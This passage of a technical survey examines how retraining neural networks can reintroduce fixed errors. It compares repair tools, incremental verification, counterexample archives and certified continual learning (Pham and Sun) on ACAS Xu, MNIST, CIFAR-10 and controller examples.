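NeuRecover's advantage in the general task is modest. It broke fewer images than retraining on six of the nine networks, but accuracy fell on seven. It did better at fixing one kind of mistake, such as cats classified as dogs. On the VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, NeuRecover fixed about 16 of 339 such mistakes and broke about 40 images of all kinds, while retraining fixed about 59 and broke about 400.

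The use of training history explains only part of NeuRecover's lower break rate. Protecting the weights that matter to improved images lowered the break rate on seven of the nine networks, but changing the search score often had a larger effect. Arachne's score uses raw counts of patched and intact images, while NeuRecover's uses proportions. On the six CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST networks, NeuRecover's break rates ranged from 9 to 35 per cent with Arachne's score and from 0.7 to 9 per cent with its own.

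A later study by You and colleagues ran NeuRecover on its own benchmark. On CIFAR-10, NeuRecover's rates correspond to about 47 patched and 69 broken images out of 5,000. It failed on another dataset because successive versions of the network differed too little to show which neurons were at fault, and it could not run on an ImageNet network that came without earlier versions. A repair loop can avoid this last problem by saving the network's weights every round.

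### An industrial attempt at repair without regression

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Fujitsu, first presented in 2023, to eliminate regressions. Many customers are not IT experts and may expect a repaired network to behave like repaired conventional software. The looser of the paper's two requirements is that overall accuracy must not fall. The stricter one is that no correctly classified image in the category under repair may become misclassified.

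The network sorted car images into seven classes, with a dataset of 10,186 images. Nobody had recorded its training history, so the team used a simplified tool, NeuRecoverLite, which selects weights that influence failed images but not passed ones. They ran each of 66 settings ten times. In some settings, a single regression among the sampled images set a candidate's score to zero.

The results depended on what was being repaired. Repairs for partly hidden cars kept overall accuracy from falling but still caused errors on individual images that the network had previously gotten right. Repairs for front and rear views avoided both problems and slightly improved accuracy. They did so again when these views had been rare in training and became common later, but the gain was even smaller. Attempts to prevent every regression on both training and test data left very few repairs, sometimes only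 one or none. Some settings barely changed the weights.

Doubling the sample of correct images from 500 to 1,000 increased the number of regressions. The score contains the term α × (intact images / sampled images), so with α at 6, breaking one image lowers the score by 0.012 when the sample has 500 images but only 0.006 when it has 1,000. A larger sample therefore needs a larger α to give each broken image the same weight.

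The NeuRecover and Fujitsu studies both count individual images, and those counts do not show whether a property still holds. A break rate of 0.2 per cent is low for a classifier, but a property is lost if even one input in its region breaks.

### Reusing proofs after the weights change

Most verifiers that can settle a property completely use branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. Otherwise, unless it has found a real counterexample, the verifier splits the problem in two, for example by whether a certain ReLU is on or off, and computes a bound for each part. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the bound is zero or more at every leaf.

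IVAN, the tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), saves this tree and starts from its leaves when verifying an updated network, instead of rediscovering the splits. It also removes splits that barely improved the bound and favours those that worked well. In a small worked example, verification from scratch takes nine bound computations, reusing the tree takes five, and reusing a pruned tree takes three.

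IVAN recomputes every bound with the new weights, so its proofs are valid however much the weights have changed. If a leaf of the old tree no longer passes, IVAN splits it further. An unsuitable tree can slow verification.

The reported speedups averaged 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. Hard queries sped up the most, with one falling from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. However, Ugare and colleagues had updated the networks by rounding their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, not by retraining them. Coarser rounding reduced the speedup. On ACAS Xu, IVAN was 9.5 times faster after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times faster after 8-bit rounding.

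A separate test, in which they randomly perturbed every weight of five image classifiers, is a better guide to retraining:

| Size of the change to each weight | Speedup across the five networks | Networks on which IVAN was slower than starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.29 to 1.97 times | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 0.57 to 1.57 times | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 0.57 to 1.05 times | 4 |

Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2 per cent change larger overall than typical fine-tuning, so a short repair round may keep most of the benefit, while a long one may lose it. Neither is certain, because training steps push the weights in a consistent direction and random changes do not. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also describes incremental verification as relying on a network with the same architecture and similar parameters.

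Ugare and colleagues also prove when the old tree will be enough without further splits, but only for changes to the last layer. The size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, must be at most

|LB| / (‖C‖ η).

LB is the verifier's lower bound on the margin, ‖C‖ is the length of the vector that combines the outputs into the margin, and η is the greatest possible length of the last hidden layer's output. Repaired networks often have thin margins, which make the limit small. For example, if the margin is the difference between two outputs, LB is 0.0001 and η is 10, the limit is about 0.000007. The theorem does not cover retraining all the weights.

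### Why learned conflicts do not survive retraining

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse a different part of the verifier's work. When the verifier shows that a combination of ReLU states cannot lead to a violation, their method records it as a conflict, and later queries can skip every case that contains it. They prove this is safe when the later query is about the same network and its input region and forbidden outputs lie within the earlier query's. A smaller box cut from the original region meets this condition.

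A conflict recorded for one network may not hold after retraining. Suppose one neuron is on when x is above 0.6 and another is on when x is below 0.5. The verifier records a conflict because they can never both be on. If retraining moves the first threshold to 0.4, both neurons are on for x between 0.4 and 0.5. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this interval, so it could miss a counterexample at 0.45 and report that a false property is proved. Reusing an outdated conflict can therefore make the result wrong, whereas reusing an outdated tree in IVAN only slows verification.

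Conflicts can still speed up the checks within a round. In the spacecraft loop, Elsaleh and colleagues reused the conflicts from each query when checking the smaller boxes cut from it, always on the same version of the network. The average time for the 491 harder queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, reducing the total from about eleven and a half hours to about six. The verifier also resolved all 491 within the 20-minute limit, up from 489. A loop that uses this method must delete its conflicts after each retraining, but it can keep the stored counterexamples and the split trees.

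## Keeping all past counterexamples in the training set

The most direct protection against a counterexample returning is to store every counterexample and train on all of them in every round. This rule comes from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that meets a specification. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) analyses the standard method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It resembles the repair loop, but a learner proposes programs instead of retraining a network, and each new candidate must be right on every counterexample found so far. The learner is typically a logic solver, so its candidates meet this requirement exactly.

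If the learner keeps every counterexample and the number of possible candidates is finite, the loop must end, because each counterexample permanently rules out at least the candidate that produced it. A learner that forgets counterexamples may propose A, then B, then A again. With infinitely many candidates, as Jha and Seshia note, the loop is not guaranteed to end. Neural networks are in practice the infinite case, since a network with just 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^416,000 possible settings.

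### The guarantee and its condition

If each retraining round continues until the network satisfies the required property at every stored counterexample, none of them can reappear in the new network. Including them in the training data is not enough to guarantee this, because gradient training usually lowers the average loss, which can fall while the network still violates the property at some of those points.

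Suppose the archive holds 100 points, and the 10 newest each violate the property by 1. The loss, which is the average violation, is 0.1. Retraining fixes all 10 but makes one previously repaired point violate the property by 2. The loss falls by 80 per cent, to 0.02, even though an old counterexample has returned.

A fixed training budget has the same weakness. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for learning controllers, computes its loss on the whole buffer of stored points at every step. But each round runs for a set number of epochs, and the first stage can end with a violation rate just under 1 per cent, so some stored points may still fail. To get the guarantee, a loop has to check the margin at each stored point and continue training until all of them pass.

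Training sometimes fails to satisfy the conditions at all the stored counterexamples. The conditions may contradict each other, the network may be too small, or the optimiser may be stuck. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes loops that start from a poor network, cannot eliminate their counterexamples, and fail as these accumulate. Its remedy is to train the controller until it almost works before starting the counterexample rounds. A repair loop usually has this advantage already, since it starts from a trained network.

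### A Lyapunov function in three rounds

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system an energy-like value that is zero at a resting point, positive elsewhere and always falling as the system moves, which proves that the system settles there if it starts close enough. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, train a small network V to be such a function. Their example system has two state variables, x and y, which change at the rates −x + xy and −y. V must meet the conditions throughout a circle of radius 100 around the resting point (0, 0). The network has two hidden neurons that square their inputs, so

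V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

In the first round, training finds four weights for which V is positive and falling at every point of a random sample. The verifier then finds a point in the circle where V does not fall. The second round adds this point to the sample and retrains. V then meets the conditions at every point in the enlarged sample, but the verifier finds a different counterexample. After a third round of training, with both counterexamples in the sample, the verifier proves that none remain.

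A simpler version with one adjustable weight, V = x² + cy², shows what each stored point contributes. V falls at a point with y above 1 only if

c > x²(y − 1)/y².

A counterexample at (60, 10) therefore forces c above 324, and one at (90, 5) forces it above 1,296. With c just above 1,296, V still fails to fall on about half a per cent of the circle, near its left and right edges, and a random sample could easily miss those points. At c = 2,500 the condition holds everywhere. Raising c never breaks a point that already passed, so every later counterexample in this version was already a violation at the start. Retraining the four-weight network, by contrast, can also create new violations.

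Abate and colleagues use a training loss that penalizes each violation and gives a much smaller reward for each condition that holds with room to spare. If the reward is a thousandth of the penalty, a surplus of 2,000 at one point cancels out a violation of 2 at another, so the total can be zero even though a point fails. A training loop therefore has to check points individually, and theirs passes a candidate to the verifier only when the conditions hold at every sample.

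Abate and colleagues warn that adding one or two counterexamples at a time can make the network overfit them, which often leads to a long series of counterexamples close to one another. They therefore add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample. They cannot guarantee that the loop ends, and they stop it after 100 rounds. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) offers the same kind of loop as a general tool. It can train a controller alongside the function that certifies it, and also stops at a time limit if it has found no proof.

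### Training a controller to zero loss

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) apply the rule to a spacecraft docking task in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. One network steers the craft, and a second network, the certificate, gives each state a value V. V must be at most 1 at every starting state and above 1 at every unsafe state. Wherever V is at most 1, it must also drop by a small fixed amount at each step until the craft reaches the dock. If all three conditions hold, the craft docks safely from every starting state.

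Each round trains both networks together until the loss is exactly zero. The loss adds up only violations, so a total of zero means that every training point passes. A verifier then searches for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the loop samples points nearby, adds them to the training data and retrains. The learning rate is 0.005 in the first round and 0.0001 afterwards, because Mandal and colleagues treat later rounds as fine-tuning and want to avoid overfitting the new points. The smaller steps should also limit regressions at points between the stored ones. However, the loss only requires stored points to pass by a margin of about 0.0001.

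Training can also remove the violation at a stored counterexample without improving the controller. V is required to decrease only where it is at most 1, so raising V above 1 at that point is enough. If training raises V this way over a wide region, starting states may also end up with values above 1. Mandal and colleagues warn of this problem and include enough starting states in the training data to penalize it.

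They ran the loop five times for each of five starting squares, with half-widths from 1 to 5 and a limit of 12 hours per run. The plain version succeeded in one of 25 runs, on the smallest square. A second version fixes the certificate's values at goal and unsafe states by hand, so the network doesn't have to learn them and retraining can't break them. It worked for half-widths up to 3 but never for 4 or 5. They also trained a chain of certificates, each of which guides the craft into the area that the previous one covers. Five of these covered a half-width of 11 in just over 5.7 hours. Keeping every counterexample was therefore not enough to make the loop finish, and the larger gains came from reducing what each network had to learn.

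### What happens when training forgets

Few studies directly compare storage policies. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) do so in *SoundnessBench*, although their aim is roughly the opposite of repair. They build networks with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. Each network must give a wrong answer at one planted point in a small region, and a falsifier must find no other mistake there. In every epoch, the falsifier looks for the worst input it can find in each region, expressed as a perturbation of the region's centre, and training corrects the network at that input.

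Training had difficulty converging when the loss included only the newest perturbation. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting the network on a new perturbation often made it fail on perturbations from earlier epochs. They therefore used a sliding window, averaging the loss for each region over the perturbations from the most recent w epochs. They tested four window lengths, training five networks for each setting with ten planted counterexamples per network. The table gives the average number of counterexamples that stayed hidden.

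| Region half-width and number of inputs | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 | w = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 25 inputs | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2, 75 inputs | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5, 25 inputs | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5, 75 inputs | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

A planted counterexample counts only if strong falsifiers find no counterexample anywhere in its region, so a network that fails again on old perturbations scores badly. This measures forgetting indirectly, but the effect is large. A memory of ten epochs was no better than none. In the last setting, a memory of 100 epochs did slightly better than one of 300, though a difference of 0.8 over five networks may be due to chance.

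Training lasts 5,000 epochs, so even the longest window covers only 6 per cent of the history. Zhou and colleagues did not test a full archive, so their results leave open whether it would do better still. Their planted points also created an unusually severe conflict. In the two networks they examined, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs with the correct answer, and the output had to change sign over that distance. A repair loop with compatible properties may not need to keep counterexamples for as long.

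### Comparing the three policies

| Policy | Stored points that retraining protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latest counterexamples only | Those from the current round | Any earlier repair can fail again |
| Recent window | Those from the last few rounds | A point loses protection when it leaves the window |
| All counterexamples | Every one, if training clears them all | Training takes longer and may stop being able to clear them |

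*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) presents two methods. One adds each round's counterexamples to a growing training set. The other keeps no past counterexamples and directly reduces the worst violation it can find on the current network. The second method needs less memory, but it can correct an old violation that returns only if the search finds it again.

In the earlier example with two weights and two conditions, a window of the two most recent counterexamples would stop the alternation as well as a full archive would. If three conditions failed in turn, that window would always be missing one. A window therefore has to be longer than the interval between successive failures of the same property, and that interval isn't known in advance.

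A limit on the number of stored points can also cause problems when rounds differ in size. If one round adds 500 counterexamples to property 2, a buffer with room for 500 loses all its counterexamples to property 8. A separate quota for each property prevents this.

Some recent loops mix the policies. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, keep the newest 16,384 counterexamples in a buffer. In up to six later refinement passes, they also pin the counterexamples found by a fresh search and draw half of each counterexample batch from the pinned points. On five test systems, leaving out refinement shrank the certified region by up to 15 percentage points, but this does not isolate the effect of pinning, because refinement also adds training. Unlike a repair loop with a fixed specification, the method can tolerate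 counterexamples it fails to clear, because a final step shrinks the region until it contains none of those found.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) stores worst-case points in a ranked buffer. Ranking helps find the next point to fix, but a limited buffer ranked by current violation would first drop the repaired points, which are the ones that need protection from regression.

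### The cost of a growing archive

Keeping every counterexample rarely takes too much storage. With two conditions, 20 neighbours per counterexample and a limit of 100 rounds, the loop that Abate and colleagues describe adds at most 4,200 points. Training time grows faster, because each round also trains on the points from all earlier rounds. If each round adds 10 points and makes one pass over the data, 100 rounds process 50,500 points in total when all points are kept and 1,000 when only the latest 10 are. This growth usually becomes a problem sooner for methods that give a solver one hard constraint per stored point.

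Near-duplicate counterexamples slow training and also distort it. If the archive holds 1,000 almost identical counterexamples to one property and a single counterexample to another, an average loss gives the first property 1,000 times the weight of the second. One solution is to divide the input region into cells and train on one point per cell. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which keeps counterexamples across rounds, moves each one to the worst violation nearby before training on it, so several counterexamples from the same faulty area may end up at the same point.

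A large archive can also crowd out the data for the network's ordinary task. If 9,000 stored counterexamples and 1,000 task examples share one pool, nine-tenths of a typical batch will be old counterexamples. Task accuracy may then fall, even though most of those points already satisfy their properties by a wide margin. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) uses two datasets to train a network that marks out the safe states of a controlled system. For a pendulum, one dataset holds 100,000 fixed sample points and the other holds the counterexamples. A repair loop can likewise store task data and counterexamples separately and give each set a fixed share of every batch.

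The experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that collecting many counterexamples per round can be worth the extra storage. Their pendulum network still violated a condition after 200 epochs on the fixed data alone. Their verifier divides the state space into small cells and returns the centre of every cell it cannot clear. After they added these points to the training data, the network passed verification at epoch 240. A competing loop, whose verifier returned only a few counterexamples at a time, reached its limit of 100 rounds and still failed at 0.77 per cent of test points. The two verifiers also differed in speed and method, so the number of counterexamples may not explain the whole gap.

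### Which points a loop can safely discard

For simple models, some stored points are permanently redundant. In the Lyapunov example with one weight, the point that forces c above 1,296 makes the point that forces it above 324 unnecessary. In a linear network whose allowed outputs form a convex set, any input on the straight line between two passing inputs also passes. This rule doesn't hold for deep networks, because new weights can make an input between two passing inputs fail. A successful proof covers only the current weights, so the stored points remain useful if the network is retrained.

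The safer course is to remove points from training without removing them from the archive. A round then works like this:

1. Train on a small working set containing the new counterexamples and the old ones with the thinnest margins, until every point in it passes.
2. Test the network on the whole archive.
3. Add any point that fails to the working set and return to step 1. If none fails, the round ends.

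This gives the same guarantee as training on the whole archive. If training fixes every point in the working set on each pass, the process ends after at most as many passes as there are archived points, because the working set only grows during a round. Testing 100,000 points on a network the size of ACAS Xu takes little computation compared with training on them repeatedly.

Age is a poor reason to delete a counterexample from the training set. The property must still hold on an input found in the first round, even if the network that failed there no longer exists. A counterexample becomes invalid only when the specification changes, for example when the input region shrinks and no longer includes it.

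### Regression between the stored points

Even a full archive leaves the inputs between its points unprotected. Suppose a property requires an output of at least zero for every x from 0 to 1. The network outputs 0.1 throughout, and the archive contains x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. A round that repairs another property then subtracts 5t(x) from the output, where

t(x) = max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6).

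Three ReLU neurons can compute t, a triangular bump that is zero outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The network still outputs 0.1 at both stored points, so they add nothing to the loss. But at x = 0.5 the output has fallen to −0.4, and the property now fails everywhere between 0.42 and 0.58, where it previously held.

Training on samples near each counterexample, which need not be counterexamples too, makes it harder for the network to correct a single point and leave its surroundings wrong. In this example, samples within 0.05 of the stored points would still miss the new violation, because they cover only 0.15 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.85. Neighbourhood samples help most when the next violation is close to an old one.

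Covering a whole region this way is usually impractical. If the margin changes by at most K times the largest change in any input coordinate, a stored point with margin m guarantees the property at every point whose coordinates all lie within m/K of its own. For m = 0.1 and K = 10, that distance is 0.01, and covering a five-dimensional box with sides of length 1 would take 50⁵ points, or about 312 million. With the margin of 0.0001 that repair loops often use, it would take about 3 × 10²³. K also changes with the weights, so the loop would have to recompute it after every round.

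Neighbourhood samples also do not protect properties that have never failed. Protecting those properties requires training points from elsewhere, such as regions where the verifier has already proved them.

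## Replaying samples from regions already proved safe

Replay, which mixes old or regenerated examples into each new round of training, can help protect properties that have never produced a counterexample. A repair loop can replay part of the original training data, or it can sample new inputs from a region where a verifier has already proved the property. The original data may contain hardly any inputs from that region.

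### Why old training data can miss a property

Property 3 of ACAS Xu applies to a very small region of the input space. After scaling, each of the network's five inputs covers a range about 1 wide. In the version that Pham and Sun use, the region is a box with sides of 0.0049, 0.019, 0.0066, 0.2 and 0.2, which fills about one part in 40 million of the space. A million training inputs spread evenly over the space would miss the box about 98% of the time. Real training data are not spread evenly, but a random selection of them can still easily miss the region.

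Robustness properties have even smaller regions. Such a property requires the network to give the same label to every image that differs from a chosen image by at most a small amount in each pixel. If the chosen image comes from the test set, the training set probably contains no image from the region. Replaying old training images can then help only indirectly, by keeping the label unchanged on similar images.

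*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found that replaying a small store of old examples is enough to preserve the internal features that separate old classes, but keeping the network's outputs correct usually takes a much larger store. A property restricts the outputs, so a network can violate it even if the features needed to satisfy it survive.

### Letting the old network label new samples

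*Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) traces two methods for preserving earlier learning to a 1995 paper by Robins. Rehearsal mixes stored data from earlier sessions into new training, while pseudorehearsal stores no data and uses the network itself to generate examples. In the version that *Pseudo-Recursal* (2018) describes, a program draws random inputs, records the old network's outputs on them, and trains the new network to reproduce those outputs. This method is weak for images because random pixel values do not resemble a real image.

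This weakness largely disappears for a proved property. The property defines its region exactly, so random inputs from the region represent it well. The proof also guarantees that all of the old network's outputs there are allowed, so they are safe to use as labels. If a region has not been proved safe, copying the old network's outputs there could train a violation back in.

However, the copied labels are stricter than the property. Property 3 allows four of the five advisories, but training on a sample labelled "weak left" pushes the network towards that advisory alone. If a later repair would change the advice there to "strong left", replaying the sample works against that change, even though the property permits it.

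### Certified continual learning

Pham and Sun built a retraining method around such samples and called it certified continual learning. It starts from a certificate for each proved property, which consists of a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. A verifier called DeepPoly calculates these bounds, which hold for all inputs in the property's region. Any values within one layer's bounds must produce values within the next layer's bounds, and the output layer's bounds must imply the property. A program can check a certificate one layer at a time, which takes much less work than verifying the network again.

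Retraining then has four steps:

1. Draw a few random inputs from each certificate's region, label them with the old network, and add them to the new training data. These are the reminders.
2. Train on the combined data with an extra penalty, the regulariser, for neurons that leave their certified bounds.
3. Check each certificate on the new weights. If one no longer holds, run the verifier again, and if it proves the property, store the new bounds.
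4. If the verifier cannot prove the property, adjust the biases (the constants added in each layer) to bring neurons back within their bounds. Pham and Sun call this clipping.

They used five reminders for each ACAS Xu network and ten for each certificate elsewhere. They kept the numbers low because reminders are distributed differently from ordinary training data and could change the network's behaviour unexpectedly.

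The regulariser is zero for any training input outside the certificate's region. Inside the region, Pham and Sun define it as a sum over all neurons that fall outside their intervals, each adding its squared distance from the interval's midpoint. For an output with bounds of 0.4508 and 1.9311, the penalty is zero at 1.93 and about 0.56 at 1.94. The experiments multiply this penalty by 0.001. New training data rarely fall inside the region, so the regulariser would have little effect without the reminders.

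The method can also add neurons for a new task. These receive signals from the old neurons but send none back, so training them cannot change the old neurons' values. A second penalty discourages changes to the old weights. Even if the old neurons stayed the same, a robustness property could still break, because a new output could score higher than the correct one.

Clipping uses simple arithmetic. A neuron's value before ReLU is w·x + b, where x is the list of values from the previous layer and b is the bias. The certificate limits x, so w·x has a known minimum and maximum. To keep the neuron between its bounds l and u, the bias must satisfy

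l − min(w·x) ≤ b ≤ u − max(w·x).

The method chooses the midpoint of this range. A bias shifts the neuron's range of values but cannot narrow it, so clipping fails if w·x varies by more than u − l.

When there are several certificates, a single bias has to suit all of them. The method goes through the certificates one by one and drops any that it cannot satisfy together with those it has already accepted. The order of the list can therefore affect which properties are kept, so it makes sense to put the most important ones first. Pham and Sun prove that every certificate remaining at the end is valid, but they do not prove that any will remain.

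### Restoring property 3 on one ACAS Xu network

Pham and Sun trained their own ACAS Xu networks, which select the advisory with the highest score instead of the lowest, as in the original networks. For their networks, property 3 requires that clear of conflict never have the highest score. They retrained the networks on inputs from the region of property 10, which requires clear of conflict when the intruder is far away. This broke property 3 on one network, and they tried to restore it by clipping the last layer.

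The table covers the two outputs that matter. The ranges of w·x follow from the limits that Pham and Sun report.

| Output | Certified bounds | Range of w·x after retraining | Lowest bias allowed | Highest bias allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −3.350 to 1.753 | −3.223 to 2.890 | −0.127 | −1.137 |
| Weak right | 2.041 to 2.386 | 0.705 to 2.432 | 1.336 | −0.046 |

In both rows the lowest allowed bias is above the highest, so no bias works. The other three outputs had the same problem.

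However, the certificate is stricter than the property. It proves property 3 by showing that weak right always scores at least 2.041 and clear of conflict never scores above 1.753. The property would still hold if the weak-right score rose or the clear-of-conflict score fell. To find which bounds can change, the method computes a Craig interpolant, a condition that follows from the certificate and still implies the property. Here, the interpolant requires weak right to score at least 0.288 higher than clear of conflict.

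The method then moves each of the two harmless bounds outwards by its absolute value. The upper bound for weak right rises from 2.386 to 4.772, and the lower bound for clear of conflict falls from −3.350 to −6.699. This allows biases from −3.477 to −1.137 for clear of conflict and from 1.336 to 2.341 for weak right. The midpoints, −2.307 and 1.838, keep clear of conflict below 0.59 and weak right above 2.54 throughout the region. Property 3 therefore holds again, as long as the earlier layers stay within their own bounds. The other three outputs do not need fixing, because it is enough for one advisory to always score higher than clear of conflict.

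Accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent, as expected, because a bias applies to every input and not only to those in the property's region. With larger relaxations, in which Pham and Sun moved the bounds by two or three times their size, accuracy dropped steeply before levelling off. This network was the only one of the 45 in their main experiments that needed clipping, so the evidence for this step comes from a single case.

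### Results after one retraining

The main experiments used four kinds of network:

- **ACAS Xu:** 42 networks that satisfied property 3, retrained on inputs from the region of property 10.
- **MNIST (handwritten digits):** one network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with 25 robustness properties that allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01.
- **CIFAR10 (small colour photographs):** one network trained on five classes of object and then on the other five, with 25 robustness properties and a pixel limit of 0.001.
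- **Census:** one network that predicts whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, with ten fairness properties that require the same prediction when only the person's gender changes. Its new training data were cases of discrimination that a testing tool had generated.

Each cell in the next table gives the number of properties still proved after retraining, followed by the network's accuracy.

| Method | ACAS Xu (42 properties) | MNIST (25 properties) | CIFAR10 (25 properties) | Census (10 properties) |
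|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 37; 89.3% | 0; 46.9% | 0; 37.0% | 10; 81.9% |
| With reminders only | 41; 89.5% | 25; 75.3% | 25; 29.6% | 10; 83.5% |
| With 20% of old data | 42; 90.8% | 23; 93.0% | 4; 46.8% | 10; 84.1% |
| Full method | 42; 89.4% | 25; 74.7% | 25; 33.0% | 10; 82.6% |
| Full method and 20% of old data | 42; 90.7% | 25; 93.2% | 25; 39.8% | 10; 84.1% |

Adding the replayed samples to ordinary retraining preserved 101 of the 102 properties, and adding the regulariser and clipping preserved the remaining one. The full method increased training time by less than 10% on every network.

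Old training data protected the properties less reliably than reminders did. On ACAS Xu, old data preserved one more property than the reminders alone, and on MNIST they preserved 23 of the 25 properties, even though probably none of the old images lay inside the regions. On CIFAR10, however, they preserved only four, while 250 reminders preserved all 25. Old data were much better at maintaining accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.0 per cent with old data and 75.3 per cent with reminders.

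The Census network kept all ten fairness properties without any protection. Pham and Sun suggest that retraining does less damage when the new data resemble the old, as they did for Census and ACAS Xu. These networks are therefore a weak test of the remedies, and most of the evidence comes from the two image classifiers.

### Results after four retrainings

Pham and Sun also trained an MNIST network and a CIFAR10 network on two classes, then retrained each in four rounds, adding two classes per round. They proved 25 robustness properties after the first stage and counted how many certificates still held after each round.

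| Network and method | Certificates held | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary retraining | 25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100.0, 48.1, 30.9, 24.6, 19.5 |
| MNIST, 20% of old data | 25, 22, 24, 24, 25 | 100.0, 97.4, 93.3, 91.7, 90.1 |
| MNIST, full method | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100.0, 91.1, 60.1, 44.8, 34.2 |
| MNIST, full method and old data | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100.0, 97.8, 93.7, 92.3, 89.5 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary retraining | 25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 88.7, 38.9, 26.9, 22.3, 17.4 |
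| CIFAR10, 20% of old data | 25, 18, 15, 17, 8 | 88.7, 67.9, 48.6, 46.1, 45.8 |
| CIFAR10, full method | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 88.7, 52.2, 40.6, 30.4, 18.2 |
| CIFAR10, full method and old data | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 88.7, 57.4, 45.7, 38.6, 33.8 |

With old data alone, properties regressed and recovered without any deliberate repair. The MNIST network lost at least three certificates in the first retraining but ended with all 25. The CIFAR10 network lost at least 19 over the four rounds and regained at least two. These figures are minimums because losses and gains within a round cancel out in the totals.

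Because DeepPoly uses approximate bounds, the counts for old-data replay may reflect both new violations and regions that are still safe but that DeepPoly can no longer prove safe. The zeros for ordinary retraining are easier to interpret because the networks had forgotten the old classes and probably misclassified even the original images.

### What a surviving property is worth

The full method without old data kept all 25 certificates on MNIST while accuracy fell to 34.2 per cent. Pham and Sun broke the final accuracy down by digit:

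| Digits | Protection in the last round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Certificates and reminders | 64.4% and 78.1% |
| 2 to 7 | None | 0.0% |
| 8 and 9 | New training data | 95.2% and 96.9% |

The network satisfied its whole specification even though it could no longer recognise six of the ten digits, because the specification covered only small variations of 25 images of 0 and 1. It even misclassified more than a third of the zeros.

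Other specifications can also be met in useless ways. An ACAS Xu network that never advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy property 3 everywhere, but it would keep telling pilots to turn when there was no danger. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, encountered a similar problem when training controllers to be provably stable within a region that the training helps to define. Shrinking the region to almost nothing would satisfy the stability condition, so they added a loss term that rewards a larger region.

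Pham and Sun note that in practice each new task may bring its own properties, and the certificates for those properties would then protect the task in later rounds. Adding old data also helps a great deal. In the last MNIST network trained with both the full method and old data, accuracy ranged from 74.8 per cent for the digit 5 to 97.9 per cent for the digit 1.

On CIFAR10, the combination kept all 25 certificates, whereas old data alone kept eight, but its final accuracy was 12 percentage points lower. On MNIST the difference in accuracy was only 0.6 points. Pham and Sun think the regulariser is the likely cause of the lower accuracy on CIFAR10. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because none of them combined old data and reminders without the penalties.

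### Using reminders in a repair loop

A repair round usually corrects mistakes on an existing task, while the image experiments add new classes. Training only on new classes strongly pushes the network away from predicting the old ones, so ordinary retraining may look worse in these experiments than it would in a repair loop. The ACAS Xu experiment is closer to repair, since the inputs and advisories stay the same and only the region changes. Five of the 42 networks (about 12 per cent) lost their proof of property 3 after one ordinary retraining. If every round had the same independent risk, fewer than half of the networks would still have the proof after six rounds. However, the experiment had only one round, and its new data were not counterexamples.

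The networks were also small. The MNIST network had 75 hidden neurons before its single retraining and 150 afterwards. Drawing reminders takes little effort at any size, but the method still needs a verifier to produce the certificates and check them when they fail. Pham and Sun expect the method to scale about as well as existing verification tools.

In a repair loop, replayed samples are most useful for the properties that the current round is not trying to fix. Before repairing property 2, for example, the loop can sample the region of property 3 and label the samples with the outputs of the latest network that the verifier has proved to satisfy property 3. If the verifier has proved a property in only part of its region, the samples should come from that part. The loop still needs its stored counterexamples and ordinary task data.

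A network retrained with replayed samples still needs to be verified, because it can violate the property at points between those samples. Ten samples per region may have been enough in these experiments only because the regions were small.

### Training on whole regions

Shi and colleagues avoid the gaps between samples by training on boxes instead of points. They divide the whole region of interest into small boxes and compute an upper bound on the violation anywhere in each box. The bound contributes to the loss until it is safely below zero, and the program splits any box that it cannot yet verify. Every box stays in the training set, so if further training creates new counterexamples in a box that has already passed, its bound adds to the loss again. This is close to replaying the region itself, although the final network still has to pass a verifier.

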